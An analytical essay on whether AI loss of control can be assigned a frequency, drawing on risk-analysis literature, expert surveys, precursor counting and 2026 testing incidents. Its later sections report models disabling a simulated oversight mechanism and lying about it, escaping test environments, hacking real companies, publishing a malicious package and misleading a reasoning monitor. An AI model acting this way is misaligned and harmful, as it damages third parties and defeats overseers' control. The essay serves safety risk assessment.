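It is unclear what counting loss-of-control events would mean. That is fairly clear for costly attacks on infrastructure, which are hard to count because they are rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, defines loss of control as situations in which one or more general-purpose AI systems escape everyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction, while others find such outcomes implausible.

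Loss of control would require AI systems to have the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. In February 2026 the report judged that existing systems lacked the ability, partly because AI agents failed at long tasks. But it noted that the length of task they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace it would have grown 2.7-fold by December, so this part of the judgement quickly becomes outdated.

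Other definitions would produce different counts, so the same year could contain several events under one definition and none under another. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. A model that ignored shutdown commands for an hour might meet that description, but not the international report's definition if an engineer could cut the power. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that people have no clear path back to control, and includes cases where people passively hand over control.

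### New, unrepeatable or final

Loss of control is hard to describe with a frequency because the event is new, it may be impossible to repeat, and it may end the series of trials. People often merge these three problems when they say that it has no frequency because it has never happened.

Novelty is the least serious of these problems. American aviation rules, which Murray and colleagues cite as a model for AI, require that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a new aircraft for a billion hours before approving it, so engineers have to infer the frequency. But it still has a clear meaning, because one flight hour is much like another and engineers can test the parts.

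It is harder to assign a frequency to an event that cannot be repeated. *On probability in risk analysis of natural disasters* discusses Åknes in Norway, where up to 100 million cubic metres of rock could slide down towards a popular tourist site. That rock can fall only once. To give the slide a frequency, a geologist must treat Åknes as one of a class of similar slopes, or imagine many copies of it. The paper argues that the frequency interpretation fails in such cases, where data are limited. The first AI systems able to escape human control would also appear only once, amid a combination of laws, companies and safety methods that will not recur.

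Geologists could still study other slopes after a slide at Åknes, but a permanent loss of control might leave no further events to count. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes two cases within the international report's definition. People can still recover, investigate and carry on if control is extremely costly to regain, but if it is impossible to regain, the outcome is locked in indefinitely, even if it falls short of extinction.

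A final event can happen only once, which changes what the vertical axis of a risk curve can mean. If an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, a century contains two on average if it can recur, but only 0.87 (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) if it cannot. In any one history, the number of final events per year shrinks towards zero as the years go on. "Frequency" can then mean only the chance of the event in a year, given that it has not happened yet, and estimating that chance by counting events would require many histories.

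### Imagined worlds

Kaplan and Garrick accept trials that exist only in thought, so they would imagine those histories. To define how often a turbine shuts down at one power plant, they imagine running that plant for millions of years. An analyst could likewise imagine a million worlds that build AI more capable than people, and ask in what fraction of them people lose control. Someone who rejected this thought experiment could still state a probability, as Kaplan and Garrick do for a horse race that will be run only once. In their view, a lack of data is a reason to use probability.

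Aven and Zio (2010), in *Some considerations on the treatment of uncertainties in risk assessment*, object to the imagined trials. They define a "chance" as a frequency in an unlimited population of similar cases. For a die, the population is obviously all the throws of that die, but for a unique situation an analyst has to invent "fictional populations of non-existing similar situations". They say it makes no sense to define such a chance for a terrorist attack, and they regard an explosion at a process plant as less clear-cut.

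The frequency of losing control depends on how the million worlds are allowed to differ. If every world copies ours exactly, nearly all of them may turn out the same way, and the frequency will be close to zero or one. If the worlds differ, someone must decide how. Suppose people lose control whenever developers rush the final safety tests. A population in which 30% of worlds rush the tests gives a frequency of 30%, and one in which 60% do gives 60%. No fact about our world determines which population is right. Coin tosses also vary, in height and spin, but almost any reasonable mix gives about half heads, so the choice of mix hardly matters.

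One reply, in Spanos's *Frequentist Probability*, is to define the long run with a statistical model. The population is then whatever the model generates, which settles which cases belong, and a computer can simulate as many trials as anyone wants. However, Spanos also expects analysts to check the model's assumptions against data, and there are no data on full loss of control. Until there are, the simulated frequencies can only reflect what the modeller assumed.

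George Apostolakis, one of the reactor analysts who warned about shared failure rates, puts less weight on the distinction. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014), in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, quote a 1990 article in which he wrote that "probability is always a measure of degree of belief". On this view, all uncertainty is lack of knowledge, and analysts distinguish between kinds of probability for convenience, so they can omit the frequency layer where it doesn't help.

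All these writers could accept "loss of control has a probability of 10%" as a report of someone's belief. They disagree about statements such as "we are 90% confident that the frequency is below 0.2 per trial". Kaplan and Garrick read this as a prediction about the result of an imagined experiment. Apostolakis reads it as a way of organising beliefs. Aven and Zio consider it meaningless until the analyst specifies the population.

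They also disagree about whether the 10% is enough on its own. Some statisticians hold that probability is a perfect way to express uncertainty and that the only difficulty is measuring people's beliefs. Flage and colleagues think this may be right when the analyst is also the decision-maker. But usually the analyst advises someone else, who can't tell from the number whether it rests on abundant data or almost none. Flage and colleagues therefore want analysts to describe the knowledge behind each probability as well.

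### Two beliefs behind the same 10%

Even where a frequency layer makes sense, it may not be worth the trouble. *A conceptual framework for risk assessment and risk management* (Aven, 2010) works through the risk from a liquefied gas plant near Stavanger, Norway, with and without the layer. Without it, the analysts assign a 0.5% probability to a gas release. If gas escapes, there is a 70% probability that it doesn't ignite at once, and then a 20% probability that it ignites later, when it can kill people nearby. Multiplying these gives a 0.07% probability of a release that ignites later.

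In the layered version, each of these numbers becomes an unknown frequency with a range, such as 0.3% to 0.7% for a release. A simulation gives a 44% probability that the frequency of a fatal accident lies between 0.04% and 0.07%, with the remaining probability spread on either side. The average is still 0.07%, and Aven questions what the second level has added. Aven recommends the simple version because the plant's owners needed to make particular decisions at particular times, whereas the second level is usually justified as a way for analysts to update their estimates consistently as data come in.

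Comparing two hypothetical beliefs about loss of control shows when the frequency layer does matter. In belief A, the analyst knows that each trial has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control, whatever happened in the others. In belief B, the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that every trial would end that way and a 90% chance that none would. This is like Ben's joke-shop coin, except that the two possibilities aren't equally likely. Most real beliefs lie between these two, so the table adds belief C, in which the chance per trial is equally likely to be 1% or 19%.

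| | Belief A | Belief B | Belief C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control in the next trial | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| At least one loss of control in ten trials | 65% | 10% | 49% |
| In the next trial, after one safe trial | 10% | 0% | 9.1% |
| In the next trial, after ten safe trials | 10% | 0% | 3.1% |

With only one trial, all three beliefs give the same forecast, so a family of curves adds nothing. Over ten trials, belief A gives a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one loss of control. Belief B still gives 10%, because every other trial would turn out the same way as the first. Both figures hold even if a loss of control ends the series, because later trials could not change whether at least one had occurred.

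The beliefs also support different policies. Under A, cutting the number of trials from ten to five lowers the total risk from 65% to 41%. Under B, the same cut makes no difference, because the first trial carries the entire risk. A safe first trial would remove all doubt under B, but the useful step is to find out which possibility is true before running it.

Someone who thinks developers will all rely on one method of control, which either works or doesn't, has a belief close to B, while someone who sees each new AI system as a separate chance of failure is closer to A. The difference is worth recording, but neither person can state their belief without defining a trial.

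### What would a trial be?

The possible units for a frequency of loss of control include a model, a release, a year and a deployed copy. Suppose an analyst gives loss of control a 10% probability next year, when developers will release five powerful models and run 200,000 copies of each. If the releases are independent, the probability is 2.1% per release. If all million copies are independent, it is about one in 9.5 million per copy.

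These figures describe the same year but lead to different forecasts for the next. If developers release ten models that year and still run a million copies in total, an analyst who counts releases gets 19%, while one who counts years or copies still gets 10%.

The choice of trial has an even larger effect on how much the analyst can learn from a year without a loss of control. If a million independent copies run safely for a year, the analyst can be 95% confident that the chance per copy is below about three in a million. But copies of one model share the same weights, the numbers learned in training, so if one copy would resist shutdown in a given situation, the others probably would too. If each model counts as one trial, the same year provides only five results, one from each model, and the 95% upper limit on the chance per model is 45%.

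Counting releases could miss a loss of control that happens before release, because developers may first use a model for their own AI research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also describes scenarios that involve many AI systems at once, which no single model or release would represent. Years are the easiest unit to count and match the rest of the risk curve, but years with weak models are a poor guide to the risk in years with strong ones.

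Loss of control may not have a clear date, either. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology grades loss of control by levels and expects it to emerge gradually, as AI models gain influence over social and economic decisions. So two historians could agree on everything that happened and still date the loss of control ten years apart.

Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks. In their cyber models, each trial is an attacker's attempt, which is a clear unit. They developed the method mainly on cyberattacks and say it may need adapting for other kinds of risk. They do not claim that it works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects over time, which seems to exclude gradual loss of control.

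Flage and colleagues introduce a chance (an unknown frequency) when the analyst judges the trials to be *exchangeable*, meaning that the order of the results doesn't affect their probability. If exactly one of ten throws of a die is a six, it is as likely to be the first as the tenth. But if one of the next ten AI models escapes control, most people would expect it to be one of the later ones, because those will be more capable. They don't judge the ten models to be exchangeable, so a single unknown frequency can't represent their beliefs.

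### Safe records with weaker models

A long safe record can therefore be much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose 30 AI models have come and gone without a loss of control. Flage and colleagues give a formula for updating beliefs about a series of exchangeable trials. If the analyst starts by treating every possible chance of failure as equally likely, then after n safe trials the probability of failure in the next one is

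1 / (n + 2)

For 30 safe models, this is 3%, but the result depends heavily on which models count as trials. If only the last two were capable enough to escape control, the analyst should count two trials, and the result is 25%. If none were, the result is 50%, which comes entirely from the starting assumption.

A model that is too weak to evade its operators will have a safe record whether or not it has any tendency to try. By Bayes' theorem, a record that is equally likely in both cases doesn't change the probability of either, so the safe record is not evidence that the model lacks this tendency.

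Weaker models can still provide evidence about tendencies, because some of them try to evade control. The international report describes laboratory tests in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. This behavior has a frequency because researchers can treat each test as a trial and count how often it happens.

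Getting from that frequency to one for loss of control is much harder. The Singapore document says the current evidence is about particular abilities, not the capacity to cause full loss of control. The international report finds too little evidence to say whether today's abilities and tendencies would scale up to full loss of control. Test results could overstate or understate the risk. Instructions to succeed at any cost may provoke behaviour that would be rare in ordinary use. But models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over to deployment.

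### When only survivors keep records

Extinction raises a further problem. Kaplan and Garrick's rule that an event's absence so far counts as evidence is right for blackouts, because people survive to record them. But anyone able to check for a past extinction will find none, however dangerous their situation has been.

Suppose an analyst thinks the yearly chance of extinction is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. We can picture this belief as 1,000 worlds, 500 with each rate. After 20 years, about 409 of the low-risk worlds and 61 of the high-risk worlds survive. People in all 470 surviving worlds have the same record, 20 years without extinction.

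The stronger argument seems to be that survival is evidence about the rate. Of the surviving worlds, 87% have the low rate, so the analyst should now give it a probability of 87%. An analyst who had written down in advance what to believe after 20 years of survival would have written 87%, and has learned nothing else since. The other argument is that the safe years are not evidence, because no observer could have seen anything else, so the two rates remain equally likely.

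Even on that view, survivors' records can mislead. Pooling the histories of all 470 surviving worlds would give 9,400 years without an extinction. Treated as an ordinary sample, those years would put the yearly chance of extinction below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. The true average among the surviving worlds is 2.2%, roughly 70 times as high. The bound is too low because the sample leaves out the 530 worlds that did not survive. Likewise, a backtest could never show that a forecast put the risk of extinction too low, because anyone able to run the test would find that no extinction had happened.

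This selection effect does not apply to every loss of control, because people could survive one and keep records, whether they remained without control or regained it after great harm. It also explains little of the safe record so far. For almost all of history, no AI system could have caused human extinction, so the record is due more to the weakness of past systems than to the luck of the survivors.

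## What can be said about a one-off outcome instead?

An analyst who can't define a frequency for loss of control can still state a single probability and give reasons for it. The alternatives are to count near misses and judge how likely one is to end in disaster, to give a range or a result that depends on stated assumptions, or to require developers to show that their systems have a particular safety property.

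### A single probability and its grounds

Published probabilities of an AI catastrophe differ widely. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Before the event, which was held at Harvard, its audience gave a mean of 50.5% on almost the same question. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger and answered more than two years after the researchers.

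The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey on a narrower event, an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of all people within five years. Respondents gave separate forecasts for a world where AI remains a capable assistant and one where, by 2030, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
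|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, 2026) reports much higher estimates from 272 experts who judged 24 risks. They gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from "dangerous capabilities" and a 21.0% chance from weapons and cyberattacks, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes catastrophe as harm that could kill millions within five years.

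The 21% and 1% estimates may conflict less than they seem to, because an event could kill millions of people and still fall far below the institute's threshold of 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people. The two percentages in Saeri's study can't be added together, because the definition of dangerous capabilities includes weapons development and hacking.

The wording of a question can change forecasts even when the subject stays the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a survey that asked in two ways when human work would be automated, and the median dates differed by more than 69 years. Experts also disagree when they answer identical questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each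 expert's own uncertainty.

Forecasters' records are of limited help in choosing between these numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 forecasts made in 2022 that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress.

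If experts tend to expect progress too late, the rapid row of the table deserves more weight than they would give it. But forecasters who are accurate about AI's abilities may not be accurate about how people will cope with them, and nobody can score the catastrophe forecasts themselves. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% probability of catastrophe by 2050 and another gives 0.5%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the evidence favours the lower figure by a factor of only 0.995/0.95, or 1.05.

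Since results can't show which forecaster to trust, readers have to rely more on the reasons each forecaster gives. An invented forecast might read: *4% for loss of control by the end of 2035, as the international report defines it. I assume that developers keep monitoring their models' reasoning. I would go to 10% if models learned to hide it, and to 2% if independent testers could reliably detect deception.* A reader can dispute each part of this and see which news should change the number, but still has no way to check the 4%.

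### Counting precursors

Reactor analysts faced a similar problem, because severe accidents were too rare to count. Since 1979, the NRC has reviewed lesser events at American reactors through its accident sequence precursor programme. For each event, analysts take what went wrong as given and use a model of the plant to calculate the probability that the core would have been damaged. An event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if at least one in a thousand.

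Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid, and the core will overheat only if two emergency diesel generators both fail. The generators in the NRC's records failed on about 0.28% of demands. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.0028², or about eight in a million. The storm is therefore a precursor, even though both generators started and the core was never hot. (A real model would include faults that can stop both generators at once, which would raise the figure.)

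The programme works because thousands of tests show how often the remaining safeguards fail. For loss of control, an analyst can count precursors but has to guess the chance that one ends in loss of control. If there are six precursors a year, a guess of 1 in 10,000 gives an expected 0.0006 losses of control a year, while a guess of 1 in 100 gives 0.06, a hundred times as many.

The count contributes far less uncertainty than the guess does. With only six precursors observed in one year, the 90% interval for their rate runs from about 3 to 11 a year, a factor of less than four. More years of counting would narrow that interval but wouldn't improve the guess much. About 300 precursors would have to pass harmlessly before the evidence favoured a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm per precursor over a 1 in 100 chance by 20 to one, which would take 50 years at six a year.

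A precursor count can still show a trend in risk. If the chance that a precursor leads to harm stays the same, twice as many precursors mean twice the risk, even if the level of risk is unknown. With AI, though, that chance probably increases as models improve, so the risk could rise even while the count falls.

### The test incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 look like candidates for such a count. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment (recounted in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic then found three cases in which its own models had entered real organisations' systems during hacking tests, and later found a fourth. Meta reported that a testing partner's mistake had given a model internet access, and that the model hacked another company (Reuters, in CP24's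 *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini models entered three companies' servers in May, during a test that an outside firm, Irregular, had apparently set up wrongly.

Anthropic published a detailed assessment of its four incidents in September. Each model was asked to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target and was wrongly told that it had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the test with stronger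 hints that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

To turn these cases into a rate, we have to divide by a number of trials, and the rate varies enormously depending on which trials we count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 test runs at the UK AI Security Institute, or 21% (95% interval roughly 11% to 35%). In Anthropic's own tests, the first three incidents involved six runs, which the company found among about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. That is a rate of 1 in 23,500. A later search of 481 million records of many kinds confirmed the four known incidents, which involved seven runs, and found no others as severe.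 That gives a rate of 1 in 69 million, but most of those runs offered no similar opportunity.

The number of events is uncertain too. There were ten if each of Google's three victims counts separately and the British test counts as one incident. But the same partner built all of the tests in Anthropic's four incidents, and grouping the ten by the test arrangement that let the models out leaves at most five. The count also depends on who has investigated. Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January, and by September Google was one of the few AI companies that had not yet disclosed a security lapse, according to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. The disclosures may therefore have clustered in one summer because that was when companies were investigating.

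Whether these incidents were precursors of loss of control is also debatable. In Anthropic's four cases, the models pursued the task they had been given, worked alone and did not try to hide what they did. Operators could end each run. To meet the international report's definition, a model would need to keep itself running elsewhere and resist people's efforts to stop it. But the models did serious things that nobody had authorised and that safety testing before their release had not predicted. The incidents are therefore evidence about one part of the path to loss of control, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

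Anthropic tested some of the safeguards that might have stopped its models, which is the kind of data the NRC has for generators. The filters on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three of the main incidents, and filters in its coding product would have blocked two. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the systems as simulated. The fault in the model would therefore also have disabled a safeguard, so multiplying separate failure rates, as with the two generators, would understate the risk.

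Last summer's rate also may not apply next year. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic has also tightened its test environments and its rules for partners. The incidents are most useful for finding and fixing faults. They provide little evidence about how often a precursor leads to a loss of control. If the ten precursors were independent, the absence of a loss of control among them rules out, with 95% confidence, only chances above about 26% per precursor.

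### Ranges and stated assumptions

SaferAI appears to have reconsidered how far it can quantify the risk of loss of control. Murray and colleagues described their method in December 2025 as "designed to be applicable" to loss of control, and the team planned to apply it there after working on other risks. In a later online exchange, a member of the team agreed that loss of control was very different from reactor accidents and said the team was taking a much more qualitative approach to it. The two statements are compatible if SaferAI keeps the early steps of the method, which define scenarios and break them into parts, and leaves out the multiplication. But the method was meant to estimate the probability of a given amount of damage, which a qualitative analysis can't do.

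Probability bands are a middle option between a full calculation and a purely verbal account. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues that sorts likelihood into levels from 0 to 8 and severity into levels from 1 to 6, where 6 is a global catastrophe. The assessor multiplies the probabilities that an AI system has a dangerous capability, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. Jackson and colleagues note that assessors must also record their assumptions and uncertainty.

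Wide bands accurately reflect poor data, but the relative uncertainty grows when they are multiplied. If an assessor can only place each of the three probabilities between 10% and 50%, their product lies between 0.1% and 12.5%. For loss of control, the middle factor would also have to change, since the harm doesn't require anyone to misuse the system.

A range may also fail to settle a decision. Suppose a safeguard would certainly prevent a catastrophe and costs 5% as much as the catastrophe would. It is worth buying on average if the probability of the catastrophe is above 5%. A range of 1% to 20% includes values on both sides of that threshold, so a cautious regulator and a hurried developer could each cite the end that suits them. An analyst who gives a range should therefore explain whether it is the spread of several experts' answers or the set of values that one person finds defensible,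 because the two call for different responses.

Forecasts that depend on a named assumption avoid some of this vagueness. The Forecasting Research Institute's table gives a 10% probability of catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. A reader who gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and treats slow progress as the only alternative, gets a total of 4.4% (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%). A reader who gives it 70% gets 7.6%. If both accept the table's numbers, their totals differ only because they disagree about how likely rapid progress is.

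The same survey suggests that AI progress matters much more for catastrophe than for ordinary crime. The median forecast for catastrophe was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, but the forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was only 52% higher, at $70 billion rather than $46 billion. Using a single uplift factor for both would therefore be badly wrong.

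A conditional forecast also reflects whatever else tends to accompany its condition. A world with rapid progress would probably differ in other ways, such as how closely governments regulate AI, so slowing progress might not reduce the risk by the full difference between the two rows.

### Requiring a safety property

For the worst outcomes, Touzet and colleagues would replace the probability estimate with pass-or-fail requirements that a system must meet however unlikely the danger. They reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine such requirements with estimates of probability. For example, an airliner must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, and a reactor's emergency cooling must cope with a burst coolant pipe even if another safety system fails at the same time.

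The US Navy's submarine safety programme goes furthest by accepting only verifiable evidence, such as measurements and tests of materials, when it certifies that a hull will stay watertight. It excludes probabilistic assessments because nobody can verify them. Touzet and colleagues argue that AI developers should likewise have to prove safety against harms so severe that their probability "must be zero", and use probabilities for everything else.

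Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet supply such proofs for AI. Engineers can list the ways a cooling system might fail because they designed its parts, whereas developers train an AI model without knowing in detail how it works. The model can be used in endless situations, it may find ways around a rule, and no one can safely stage a real loss of control to see what happens. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety developers can prove.

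In the survey by Touzet and colleagues, the submarine programme relies on verifiable evidence for hulls, which engineers understand well, and turns to probabilities for new hazards such as fires in lithium-ion batteries. Yet they want proof for AI, the newest and least understood danger.

"Zero" also overstates what any such requirement achieves. An airliner that passes the engine test can still crash if both engines fail. A proof covers only the failures that someone thought to specify, and holds only if the real system matches its description. Regulators who insisted on literally zero would have to ban the technology. That is a coherent position, which Jackson and colleagues compare to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, but it is a different policy from certification.

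Engineers can check more modest properties, such as whether a test environment has a route to the internet, before each run. They can justify this check without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was meant to be isolated, so checking the routes engineers know about may not be enough for a model that can find new ones.

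### One chart or two?

Loss of control doesn't fit on a frequency curve. The rapid-progress forecasts in the table imply a chance of catastrophe of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year after that. Plotted as a frequency, 0.2% a year would look like one event every 500 years, but the forecasts are about the next few decades and nobody expects a series of such events. Still, leaving loss of control off the chart could make its risk look like zero, and a government that must divide a budget between preventing blackouts and preventing loss of control will want to see the two risks together.

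The two kinds of harm can share a chart if its vertical axis shows the probability of at least one event in a stated period. In the invented family of curves, the probability of at least one attack of $1 billion or more in ten years is 39.5%. A catastrophe with a 0.2% chance each year has a probability of about 2% over the same period. Britain's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues give as an example, similarly places pandemics and cyberattacks on one grid of likelihood and impact. A chart of these probabilities does not show how often the recurring attacks happen, so an analyst would still need the frequency curve for those.

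Money and lives would still need separate charts. On either chart, the one-off outcome should have its own symbol and a note of who judged its probability and on what assumptions, because a smooth line through it would suggest that it came from the same kind of evidence as the other points.

Adding the harms together is riskier than plotting them together. A 0.2% yearly chance of 800 million deaths contributes 1.6 million deaths a year to the expected total. All the blackouts and poisoned water supplies in the model would add little to that, so the total would mostly be the judged probability converted to deaths per year.
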